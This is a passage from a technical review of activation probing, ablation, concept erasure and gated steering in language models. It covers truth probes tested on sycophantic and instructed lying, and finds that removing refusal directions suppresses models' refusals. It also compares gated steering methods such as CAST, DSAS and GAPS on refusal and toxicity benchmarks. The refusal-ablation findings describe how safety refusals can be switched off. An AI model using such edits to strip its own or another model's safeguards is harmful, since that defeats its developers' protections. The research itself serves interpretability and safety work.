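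Ying and colleagues trained probes on five types of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes transferred well between these types but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. In the first, sycophantic lying, the model changed its answer to agree with the user. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the researchers counted true statements as the lies. On this second dataset, a probe for literal truth should score near 0 and a probe for whether a statement fits the request should score near 1, so a score near 0.55 suggests that the probes detect a mixture of the two.

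A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, so they share a direction that can be used to detect honesty. This supports the explanation that the measurement was wrong. However, the training data included every kind of context in the test, and the labels reflected what the user expected, which is not always the literal truth.

The direction does seem to change in one simpler setting. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers, from which the model inferred the average. A probe that distinguished an average of 300 from one of 350 worked less well the further the averages were from that range. This setting involves no role or expected answer, but it varies the concept's own value, so the result is only weak evidence about how changes in the surrounding text affect the direction.

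### Rotation from layer to layer

The same dispute arises over changes across layers. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) told models either to answer honestly or to lie, and computed the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements at each layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the honest and lying directions were almost parallel in the early layers. From about layer 9 they moved apart, became perpendicular and ended up nearly opposite. The same happened when the model was told to agree with a user's false opinion, and when it had to describe left and right from another person's viewpoint.

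Yang and colleagues describe this as a rotation of the concept's direction. But a fixed direction could produce the same pattern. Suppose the hidden state has one part, t, that tracks the truth and never changes, and a perpendicular part, a, that tracks the answer the model is about to give. The difference between true and false statements is then t + a when the model is honest and t − a when it lies. The cosine similarity between the two is

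(‖t‖² − ‖a‖²) / (‖t‖² + ‖a‖²).

This value is about 1 in early layers, where a is close to zero. It falls to 0 when a and t are equally long, and to −0.8 when a is three times as long as t. The researchers kept only the trials in which the model followed its instructions, so the answer in the lying condition was always the reverse of the truth, as this explanation requires. Training a late-layer probe on honest and lying trials together could test the explanation, because the probe should still find t if it is correct.

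Yang and colleagues also copied the average outputs of individual attention heads from the lying condition into honest runs. Copying the outputs of a few middle-layer heads produced most of the change in the model's answers and much of the rotation, while copying those of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the rotation and the changed answers have a common cause, but not as proof that the rotation makes the model lie.

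No layer of Llama 3.1 8B seems to let a probe trained on one context work reliably in others. Poulis and colleagues found that polarity still matters as much as general truth at layer 12. By that layer, the honest and lying directions have already begun to separate. The two studies used different prompts, so their layers may not be exactly comparable, but choosing a better layer probably can't replace training on varied contexts.

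### Stable relations between concepts that move

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, July 2026) argues that something more abstract than a direction stays stable across contexts. The researchers placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence and in sentences that drew attention to aspects of the word such as its sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. They measured how far and in what direction each word's hidden state moved.

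Different words moved in different directions, and the main axis of variation explained only 7% to 15% of the differences. The movements still had much in common, since the reported spread corresponds to a typical angle of 38° to 50° from the average direction, compared with about 90° for unrelated directions. As with the weekdays, subtracting one word from another cancels the shared part, so only the part specific to each word can change a concept direction.

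More concrete words strayed less from the average direction, and words that moved similarly in one model tended to do so in others. Hu and colleagues used similarities from a Qwen model to predict how held-out words would move in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, and the predictions were clearly better than those made with shuffled similarities.

Relations between words can stay the same across contexts even when the direction from one word to another changes. Suppose two words are at (2, 0) and (0, 2) in one context, and at (0, 2) and (−2, 0) in another, a rotation of 90°. Their lengths and the angle between them are unchanged, but the vector from the first word to the second changes from (−2, 2) to the perpendicular vector (−2, −2). Adding the vector computed in the first context would therefore not turn the first word into the second in the other context. Hu and colleagues describe steering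 with a single vector as a useful approximation that leaves out meaningful variation.

### What a gate needs and what a vector needs

A gate is a probe, usually with a cut-off, so if a probe fails to detect a concept in role-play, a gate built from it will fail there too. But a gate doesn't require a constant direction, since one probe can work in several contexts even when the concept's shifts differ between them, as with (2, 0) and (0, 2) earlier.

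A gate also depends on the absolute level of a probe's scores, which the margin does not measure. Suppose a conversation lowers all of a probe's scores by 4, so that a factual answer goes from 3 to −1 and a false one from −2 to −6. The margin is still 5, but a gate with its cut-off at 0 would now fail to fire on the factual answer. Lampinen and colleagues saw some general lowering of this kind in the consciousness conversation. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, likewise found that text irrelevant to whether a sentence is true can noticeably change the sentence's position along a truth direction.

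Probing is less direct evidence about constant vectors, because a direction that classifies accurately across contexts can still steer badly. Ying and colleagues tested steering in Llama 8B on 1,024 factual questions, measuring the change in the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. Truth directions specific to one dataset raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, and the general direction may have done worse partly because it also reflects sycophancy, which has little to do with factual recall. Still, training on more varied contexts may improve a gate without improving the vector it controls.

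## Ablation experiments on whether a concept occupies one direction

Adding a direction to the hidden state can show that the direction is enough to change a behaviour, but not that the model relies on it when nobody intervenes, because a strong push along another direction might trigger the same behaviour. Ablation tests whether the model relies on the direction by preventing its hidden states from varying along it. If the model then stops refusing, either the refusals depended on that direction or the edit did some other damage.

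The test also includes measuring what else the ablation damages. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, require that removing a refusal direction leave the model's behaviour on harmless requests intact. The usual direction, the difference of means, falls somewhat short of this standard. Removing it lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8. Removing a direction optimised for fewer side effects lowered the score only to 56.7, and across seven models this avoided about 40% of the loss on average. Much of the damage therefore probably came from other information mixed into the difference of means.

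### Zero is an arbitrary level

Setting the component along a direction u to zero makes sense if zero means that the concept is absent. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* argues that zero usually doesn't mean this, because typical activations are often far from the origin and the normal level of most behaviours isn't "none".

Suppose the component along a refusal direction averages 9 on requests the model refuses and 5 on requests it answers, with a spread of about 1 in each group. A researcher could replace it with any of three constants:

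| New component | Position relative to real inputs |
|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation) | Far below both groups |
| 7 (mean of both groups, if equal in size) | Between the groups, where few real inputs lie |
| 5 (mean of the answered requests) | Where answered requests normally lie |

Each of the three constants gives every input the same component along u, so all three delete the same information. If the model behaves differently under different constants, the difference must come from where the edit puts the hidden state.

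The last row corresponds to the affine view of concepts. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and here the constant is the level that counts as "absent". If m₋ is the mean hidden state without the behaviour, the edit becomes

h′ = h − (h·u)u + (m₋·u)u.

The extra term made a large difference in an RWKV model, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Zero ablation of its refusal direction produced nonsense, while the affine version produced coherent text. A researcher who had tried only zero ablation might have concluded that the direction was necessary for coherent text.

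*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean ablation, which replaces a component with its mean over a set of reference inputs, deletes only the information that varies across those inputs. If they are all harmful requests, the mean in the example is 9, and the edit barely changes the refusal component. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead uses the constant that harms the model's predictions least.

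Even a well-chosen mean treats inputs unequally. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, paired true statements with false ones that were otherwise identical, and described each ablation of a neuron as a dose λ. If the neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, replacing a with v gives

λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′).

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 sets it to its value on the other statement. Suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one. Setting it to zero gives the true statement a dose of −5, which moves the activation far past the false statement's value, and gives the false statement a dose of 5, which exaggerates whatever marked it as false. Setting the activation to a dataset mean of 5 gives both statements a dose of 0. But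 if another pair has activations of 5.6 and 5.2, the same mean gives the first statement a dose of −2.

### Erasing everything a linear probe can read

After an ablation, a probe may still be able to read the concept along other directions. Methods for **concept erasure** try to remove all of them. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP). The researcher trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, removes the directions it uses, and repeats both steps on what is left until a new classifier does no better than guessing. This can take dozens of rounds, which makes the concept appear to occupy dozens of dimensions.

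Needing several rounds of INLP to remove a concept doesn't show that the concept occupies several directions. Suppose hidden states with the concept differ on average from those without it by (2, 2), and the first classifier relies only on the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves a difference of (0, 2), so a second classifier succeeds and the second round removes the other coordinate too. Removing the single direction (1, 1) would have made the means equal in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this kind of projection on gender in word vectors and found that one projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

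Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear classifiers can do no better than guessing if and only if every class has the same mean hidden state. Equal means are sufficient because, for any convex measure of error, a linear classifier's average error on a class is at least its error at the class mean. If all the classes share one mean, the classifier can therefore do no better than give every input the same score.

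Many edits make the means equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the affine edit that does so with the smallest average squared change to the hidden states. For a concept with two values, the formula reduces to

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·δ)] δ, where w = Σ⁻¹δ.

Here δ is the difference of means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the hidden states. LEACE measures the concept along w, a standard direction for a linear probe, but removes it along δ. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that LEACE is the same as ordinary ablation of δ when the hidden states have a mean of zero and equal, uncorrelated variation in every direction.

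Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to test how much language models rely on parts of speech, such as noun and verb. They erased this information at every layer in order, fitting each edit to hidden states already changed by the earlier edits. For LLaMA 7B, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69, so losing arbitrary dimensions doesn't explain the increase.

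A cruder method, which also makes the means equal but ignores correlations between features, raised the error to 3.24, above the 2.90 a model would get by predicting tokens from their frequency alone. Both methods remove all the linearly readable information about parts of speech, so more than half of the increase under the cruder method was unnecessary for removing that information. INLP is even cruder. In a related test on BERT, an older language model, LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase information about 18 parts of speech, while INLP removed 360 without erasing it completely.

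LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose hidden states with a concept lie at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and those without it lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Both means are (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing, yet distance from the origin separates the two groups perfectly. A language model's later layers are non-linear and could use such information. Because of this limit, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also tests erased representations with non-linear classifiers. Belrose and colleagues suspect that blocking every non-linear classifier without destroying other information is intractable in general.

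### Refusal as one direction or several

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal in many chat models. Later experiments have not overturned this finding, but they suggest that the direction may not be the only one that does so.

Wollschläger and colleagues searched models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families for other directions that suppress refusal when removed and cause it when added. They found cones of such directions, where a cone is the set of all combinations of a few perpendicular directions with non-negative weights. The cones had up to five dimensions, although more of the directions in larger cones had only weak effects.

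All the directions in a cone could act through the same later computation, so a cone alone doesn't imply several mechanisms. The researchers found that removing one direction can change how strongly another appears in later layers, even when the two are perpendicular. They therefore looked for directions whose removal leaves each other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several of these still affected refusal, and removing more of them together had a larger effect, which is better evidence for separate mechanisms. However, the search optimised every direction towards the same target responses, and a model may seldom use some of the directions on ordinary prompts. For one direction, the researchers confirmed that changes to the prompt alone can alter how strongly it appears.

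The refusal direction also varies with the reason for refusing. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 categories, including requests that were harmful, beyond the model's abilities or missing information. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused harmful and benign requests, but the style of refusal depended on the direction. Some directions produced safety warnings, while others led the model to stress that it isn't human or that it didn't understand.

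These results are consistent with each category's direction being the sum of a shared part and a category-specific part of equal length, with all the parts perpendicular to one another. Any two directions would then have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding either one adds the shared part, which could determine whether the model refuses, while the category-specific part affects how it refuses. But ablating one category's direction removes only half of the shared part from another category's hidden state, so ablation should transfer less well than addition.

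The ablation results broadly agree. A direction computed from all 11 categories together suppressed 70% to 87% of refusals in a mixed test, depending on the model, while most of the single-category directions suppressed under 20%. Joad and colleagues write that removing a direction based on safety refusals made refusal rates collapse on safety-related prompts, but in the mixed test a direction of this kind suppressed only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals. Different test prompts may explain part of the gap. The low figures are also hard to reconcile with the large effects that Arditi and colleagues found.

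Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusing it. They computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the full prompt, after the formatting tokens. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests. To distinguish the two directions, they followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

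The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement. The second is weaker evidence, because if the refusal direction simply promotes words associated with declining, it would favour "No" regardless of the model's judgement of harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) also finds the two directions nearly perpendicular in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, with a cosine similarity of 0.16.

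Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. This is compatible with the variety that Joad and colleagues found, since many of their categories are unrelated to harm. Zhao and colleagues' result also suggests that "harmful" and "refuse" differ in how much they depend on context, even though researchers often use the same prompts to find both directions.

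### Directions that predict a behaviour without controlling it

Removing a direction can have little effect even when the direction predicts a model's behaviour very well. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, a truth direction in Gemma 2 9B separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, but removing it at layer 20 changed only 18% of the model's true-or-false answers. The direction does have some effect, because removing 16 random components changed fewer than 1% of them. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), which studies puzzle-solving networks rather than language models, removing probe directions for Sudoku and mazes had about as little effect as removing random ones.

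As with failed steering, later layers may not use the information. Belrose and colleagues found that BERT depended most on part-of-speech information at layer 11, where erasing it from a single layer did the most damage, although previous research had found that linear probes read it best in earlier layers.

The model may have another copy of the concept at a different token position, which attention can bring back in a later layer. Erasing the concept at every layer and position removes the copies that linear classifiers can detect. If the behaviour survives, either the model doesn't need the concept for it or the model uses a non-linear copy.

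Later components can also offset the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation across many later layers, although it was incomplete and noisy.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that such components already oppose the ablated component in the intact model, rather than switching on in response to damage, and call them counterweights. Suppose one neuron adds 10 to the score for the correct answer and a later neuron responds by subtracting 4, leaving a net gain of 6. Removing the first neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10. The later neuron has only stopped subtracting, but it appears to have repaired 4 points of damage.

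To test this, the researchers varied the dose to the one or two neurons that carried just over half of the effect on true-or-false answers in each of four models. If a component switches on after damage, its response should stay flat and then jump, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion to the dose. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, including 52 counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted their responses at intermediate doses fairly well. The main experiments covered only one task, with a one-word answer. If the account holds more widely, a small ablation effect can accurately measure a component's net influence while hiding its direct contribution.

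### Context-independence after ablation

Ablation requires less consistency across contexts than adding a constant vector does. In the earlier example, a concept shifts the hidden state by (2, 0) in context A and by (−2, 0) in context B. Removing the first coordinate erases the concept in both contexts, but adding (1, 0) strengthens it in A and weakens it in B. Successful ablation in several contexts therefore suggests that the concept lies along the same line in each. It doesn't show that the concept points the same way along that line, which adding a constant vector requires.

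Ablation can also leave part of a concept behind. If the shifts are (2, 0) in A and (0, 2) in B, removing their average direction, (1, 1), leaves shifts of (1, −1) in A and (−1, 1) in B. These cancel in the combined data, so LEACE's guarantee holds there, but a probe trained on A alone can still detect the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly distinguishes erasing a concept across a whole dataset from erasing it within each group. If the behaviour still disappears in both contexts, it probably depended on the part of the shift that A and B share.

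The evidence that refusals share a component is strongest for plainly harmful requests. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) extends the claim to other languages. The evidence is much weaker across different reasons for refusing. After Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in categories such as missing information or abilities the model lacks. A vector computed from harmful requests may therefore capture what those refusals have in common but miss much of what makes a model decline other requests.

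## How gated interventions work and what they gained in tests

A vector computed from harmful requests may work well on those requests and badly on everything else. A gate lets a researcher apply the vector only to the inputs it suits. The outcome then depends on how well the gate picks out those inputs and how well the vector works on them, and a single refusal rate does not separate the two effects.

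### A condition vector and a behaviour vector

Conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, uses a condition vector c to help determine whether a prompt belongs to the target input type. If it does, CAST adds a separate behaviour vector v to the model's activations.

To compute a behaviour vector for refusal, the researchers combined 100 everyday instructions with 100 pairs of reply openings, one refusing ("Sorry I can't") and one complying ("Sure! Let me"), which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. They averaged the hidden states over the opening alone, so the vector reflects how a reply begins. To compute the condition vector for harm, they paired 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with randomly chosen everyday instructions and averaged the hidden states over every token of the prompt.

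Both vectors come from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most. This direction matches the difference of means only if the two groups differ more than the examples vary for other reasons. Suppose harmful prompts have activations (5, 1) and (−5, 1), and harmless ones have (5, −1) and (−5, −1). The difference of means is (0, 2), but PCA finds the horizontal direction, where both groups have the same values.

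The gate compares a score with a threshold θ. The score is the cosine similarity between h and its own projection onto c, which works out as

|h·c| / (‖h‖‖c‖),

the ordinary cosine similarity between h and c without its sign. With c = (4, 3), the hidden states (0, 5) and (0, −5) have cosine similarities of 0.6 and −0.6, so both score 0.6. (In practice, Lee and colleagues pass the projection through a squashing function first, which alters the score but still treats h and −h alike.)

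The score ignores the sign of a hidden state's component along c, so it can fail to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose all hidden states have the same length. If the component is −2 for harmful prompts and 2 for harmless ones, both groups get the same score and no threshold can separate them, although a linear probe would do so perfectly. If the components are instead 1 for harmful prompts and 3 for harmless ones, the score does separate the groups, but the gate has to fire on low scores.

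To set CAST's gate, the researchers therefore try combinations of layer, threshold and comparison sign (above or below θ) and keep the one with the best F1 score on the training prompts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of prompts triggering the gate that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that trigger it). A gate triggered by 80 of 100 harmful prompts and 20 of 100 harmless ones has a precision and recall of 0.8, so its F1 is also 0.8.

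Lee and colleagues warn that no range of thresholds suits every model and that the method is very sensitive to these settings. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter chat model based on Llama 3, the best harm gate fires on scores below 0.048 at layer 7, while the harm gate for another model, Zephyr, fires on scores above 0.558. The direction also varies within Hermes 2 Pro, where the gates for sexual content, hate speech and health questions fire above their thresholds and those for legal opinions and crime planning fire below.

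The method adds the behaviour vector at later layers than those where it checks the condition (layers 15 and 17 to 24 in Hermes), so a single pass over the prompt is enough to test the condition and start steering.

### Refusal rates with and without the gate

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests a model should refuse, and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused. "Constant" means adding the same behaviour vector to every input.

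| Model | Harmful: no steering | Constant | CAST | Harmless: no steering | Constant | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
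| OLMo 7B | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

In Hermes, the gate lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts by about 15 points and prevented nearly all refusals on harmless ones. The vector was the same with and without the gate, so the gate accounts for the difference. If the harmful prompts it missed were typical, these rates imply that the gate opened on roughly 81% of harmful prompts and 1.5% of harmless ones.

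Oddly, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen refused more harmful prompts with the gate than with the constant vector alone. The model is unsteered when the gate is off, so the constant vector must have turned some of the model's own refusals into replies that didn't count as refusals.

This was a fairly easy test for the gate. The harmful training prompts were machine-written variations on SORRY-Bench prompts, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, so training and test data shared their sources. Any consistent difference in style between the two collections would have helped the gate tell them apart. The criterion for refusal was also loose. Besides a trained classifier, it counted any reply containing a listed word, such as "sorry", "violence" or "consequences", as a refusal. A model that complied with a request for a violent story could easily use one of these words. This probably inflates the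 refusal rates on harmful prompts in every column, so the differences between columns are more trustworthy than the individual figures.

Performance levelled off after a moderate number of training examples. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because the method relies on distinctions the model already makes, and more data can't add new ones.

### Rules with "or" and "not"

A harm gate treats all harmful prompts alike, but a developer may want a model to refuse legal questions and answer medical ones. To make this possible, Lee and colleagues built a condition vector for each of five categories: sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health. They had GPT-4o rewrite the same everyday instructions for each category, which controls for sentence structure. For example, an instruction to write three adjectives for a day became an instruction to write three actions for a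 heist.

An "or" condition adds the behaviour vector if any of the chosen gates fires. Each gate keeps its own layer and threshold. Flipping a gate's comparison sign implements "not", making the gate fire on exactly the inputs it previously left alone. A health assistant can then refuse everything that doesn't look like a health question. This also worked on categories absent from the training data, such as gambling and malware, because the gate only has to detect health questions.

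A model restricted to hate speech refused other topics more reliably than one restricted to legal opinions. The restriction worked better the further a category's prompts were in meaning from those of the other categories, as measured by a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. A threshold can separate hate speech more cleanly than legal questions, which overlap with several other topics.

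A rule can also subtract the behaviour vector, which makes the model answer questions in a category it would otherwise refuse. Combining rules that add refusal with rules that subtract it in one model weakened the added refusals, probably because a prompt can satisfy two conditions that trigger opposite edits.

### CAST on behaviours other than refusal

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, compared CAST with a constant vector on four other targets in Llama 3.1 8B: truthfulness, power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). CAST changed all four behaviours less than the constant vector did. On TruthfulQA, for example, the score rose from 46.1 to 58.2 with CAST and to 76.8 with the constant vector.

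CAST also did less damage to accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which fell from 75.2% to 41.8% with CAST and to 14.0% with the constant vector. A loss of 33.4 percentage points is still very large for an intervention meant to leave unrelated inputs alone. The model's answers would not change with the gate off, so the gate must have opened on many of the problems. If the vector did as much damage on those problems as the constant one, the gate opened on about 55% of the full set.

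Luo and colleagues chose each strength to maximise the target behaviour, with no limit on lost capability, so the losses look worse than they need to. They were also comparing CAST with their own method. A more basic problem is that harmful requests differ visibly from harmless ones, but it isn't clear which prompts should open a gate for a behaviour like power-seeking.

### DSAS and a separate gate at every layer

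CAST makes one yes-or-no decision per prompt. The method in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS), which its researchers revised in July 2026, instead computes a number between 0 and 1 for each token at each steered layer. It needs three sets of examples:

- The source set contains the behaviour to steer away from.
- The target set contains the behaviour to steer towards.
- The control set contains neutral text that the intervention should leave alone.

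The vector comes from comparing the source set with the target set, and the gate from comparing the source set with the control set. In one demonstration, the source set was 32 sentences about bananas and the target set was 32 refusals. A gate trained to tell these two sets apart might detect anything that isn't a refusal, and would then open on most ordinary text. The control set prevented this because it contained similar sentences on other subjects, such as one giving the scientific name of the domestic cat. When the target is broad, such as non-toxic text in general, the same kind of text can serve as both target and control.

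The gate is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the entries of h into a probability:

p(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

The researchers fit w and b separately at each layer. Since they have only 64 sentences and thousands of dimensions, they first reduce the hidden states to the five directions in which they vary most. If T(h) is the state that some steering method would produce, DSAS moves a fraction p of the way towards it:

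h′ = (1 − p)h + p·T(h).

For ordinary steering, T(h) = h + αv, so the formula becomes h′ = h + αp·v, where p continuously scales the steering vector. The same gate also works with methods that don't add a constant vector, because the formula requires only the state they would produce.

The gate is trained on the average hidden state of each sentence, because the individual tokens weren't labelled, but it acts on single tokens. To test whether it could still identify toxic tokens, the researchers applied it to 2,000 online comments in which people had marked the toxic passages. Within toxic comments, the gate scored a random toxic token above a random non-toxic one 70% to 76% of the time, depending on the model. This is clearly better than chance, but much of the intervention is still applied to harmless words.

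A DSAS gate that has learned nothing useful outputs about 0.5 everywhere, so the method applies a constant vector at half strength. Tests with noise added to the training data confirmed this. A yes-or-no gate can fail more abruptly, because a badly placed threshold may leave it permanently off.

### Toxicity at the same cost in capability

Steering methods are hard to compare if one is applied more strongly than another. The DSAS paper therefore tests each method at the strength that gave the least toxic output while raising perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how badly the model predicts it) by at most 5% and lowering the MMLU score by at most 3%. The table shows the percentage of toxic output on prompts written to provoke it.

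| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.50 | 18.53 | 29.39 |
| Constant vector | 13.67 | 4.51 | 14.19 |
| Constant vector with DSAS gate | 8.64 | 3.48 | 9.79 |
| CAST | 11.46 | 14.07 | 11.13 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.42 | 6.89 | 16.32 |
| MERA | 13.23 | 4.61 | 15.28 |
| LinEAS | 9.78 | 6.50 | 15.57 |
| LinEAS with DSAS gate | 3.98 | 2.26 | 12.80 |

MERA makes the smallest change to the activations that brings a probe's estimate of toxicity below a limit, much like the capping rule of Lu and colleagues. LinEAS learns to rescale and shift every coordinate of the activations.

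The fairest comparisons are between a method and the same method with a DSAS gate, and the gate helped in all of them. This is probably because the budget is measured on Wikipedia articles and exam questions, which are rarely toxic. The gate stays low on them, so the researchers can raise the strength further before reaching the limit. Neither benchmark measures how the stronger intervention affects text on which the gate is open, so they wouldn't detect it if some of the fall in toxicity came from less coherent replies.

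CAST beat the constant vector on both Qwen models, but on Gemma it left 14.07% of the output toxic, against 4.51% for the constant vector. The Gemma gate rarely fired on the test prompts, and raising the vector's strength can't help when the gate doesn't add it. In the search, the gate's F1 was 72.8%, which requires firing on at least 57% of the toxic examples, so the threshold seems not to have generalized to the test prompts.

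The DSAS researchers ran all the baselines themselves, and their version of CAST was weak. Its F1 scores were between 70% and 73% on the three models, while a gate that always fires would score 67% if toxic and non-toxic examples were equally common. On the smaller Qwen, the chosen threshold of 0.049 was near the top of the range they searched, 0 to 0.05, so a wider search might have found a better gate. CAST and the constant vector also acted at different places in the network, CAST at layers 15 to 23 and the constant vector on the output of the attention components. AlphaSteer may have been at a disadvantage too. If it used the same sets of 32 sentences as the other methods, it had a tiny fraction of the 14,000 benign prompts that Sheng and colleagues used.

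The gate and the LinEAS edit can also be fitted together instead of one after the other. In tests of two versions of this approach, toxicity on Gemma fell to 0.91% at best, but on the smaller Qwen both versions did worse than separate fitting.

### GAPS and the gating of single coordinates

Both CAST and DSAS add the whole vector once the gate opens. GAPS (Fereidouni and colleagues, September 2026) also checks each coordinate of the hidden state, and changes it only if the coordinate carries information about toxicity in general and its current value looks toxic.

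The filter, or separability gate, uses the AUROC of each coordinate, here the probability that its value is higher for a random toxic example than for a random non-toxic one. An uninformative coordinate has an AUROC of 0.5, but its estimate varies by chance with a standard deviation of

σ₀ = √[(N₁ + N₂ + 1) / (12·N₁·N₂)],

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of examples. Fereidouni and colleagues keep a coordinate only if its AUROC is more than 7σ₀ from 0.5. With 700 examples of each kind, σ₀ is 0.0154, so the AUROC must be below about 0.39 or above 0.61.

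This rule tests only whether a difference is real, so even a small difference can pass. The researchers had 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic examples, which shrinks σ₀ to 0.0058. A coordinate with an AUROC of 0.55 then passes, although it barely distinguishes the two kinds of text.

The posterior gate checks the current value. The researchers fit one bell curve to a coordinate's values on toxic text and another to its values on non-toxic text. If the two kinds of text are equally likely beforehand, the probability that a value x comes from toxic text is

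P(toxic | x) = f₁(x) / [f₁(x) + f₀(x)],

where f₁ and f₀ are the heights of the toxic and non-toxic curves at x. The coordinate changes only if this probability is above one half. Suppose the toxic curve has a mean of 2, the non-toxic curve has a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A value of 1.5 then has a 73% chance of coming from toxic text, so the vector pushes it down, while a value of 0.5 stays as it is.

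The rule can give the wrong result when the curves have different widths. If the toxic curve has a standard deviation of 3, the rule also classifies a value of −5 as toxic, because non-toxic text almost never produces a value that far from zero. The vector still pushes the coordinate down, further from the values typical of non-toxic text.

The full edit multiplies everything together:

h′ = h + α·g(h)·(m₁ ⊙ m₂(h)) ⊙ v.

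Here g is an ordinary gate, such as the one from CAST or DSAS, m₁ and m₂ are the lists of zeros and ones that the two checks produce, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries.

Fereidouni and colleagues used the same perplexity and MMLU limits as the DSAS researchers, but measured MMLU by the probability assigned to the correct option. Without steering, 6.52% of continuations from Gemma 3 4B and 6.42% from Qwen 3 1.7B were toxic. The table shows the rates with steering.

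| Model and main gate | Main gate only | With separability | With posterior | With both (GAPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, CAST | 3.70 | 2.78 | 3.06 | 2.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B, DSAS | 3.52 | 2.06 | 1.26 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, CAST | 3.56 | 3.20 | 2.16 | 2.12 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, DSAS | 4.06 | 3.18 | 1.86 | 2.32 |

The largest drop came on Gemma with DSAS, which is also the setting where the researchers tuned the cut-off of 7σ₀. The tuning doesn't explain much of that drop, because all five cut-offs they tried gave rates between 0.40% and 0.70%. The drop was smaller elsewhere, and on Qwen with DSAS the posterior gate did better without the separability gate.

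A second task was to stop the models from mentioning a concept, such as footballs or clouds. Adding GAPS to DSAS lowered mentions on Gemma from 68% to 53% of the unsteered level, and on Qwen from 66% to 59%. Even the most selective intervention therefore left more than half of the mentions, at least within the same limits on lost capability.

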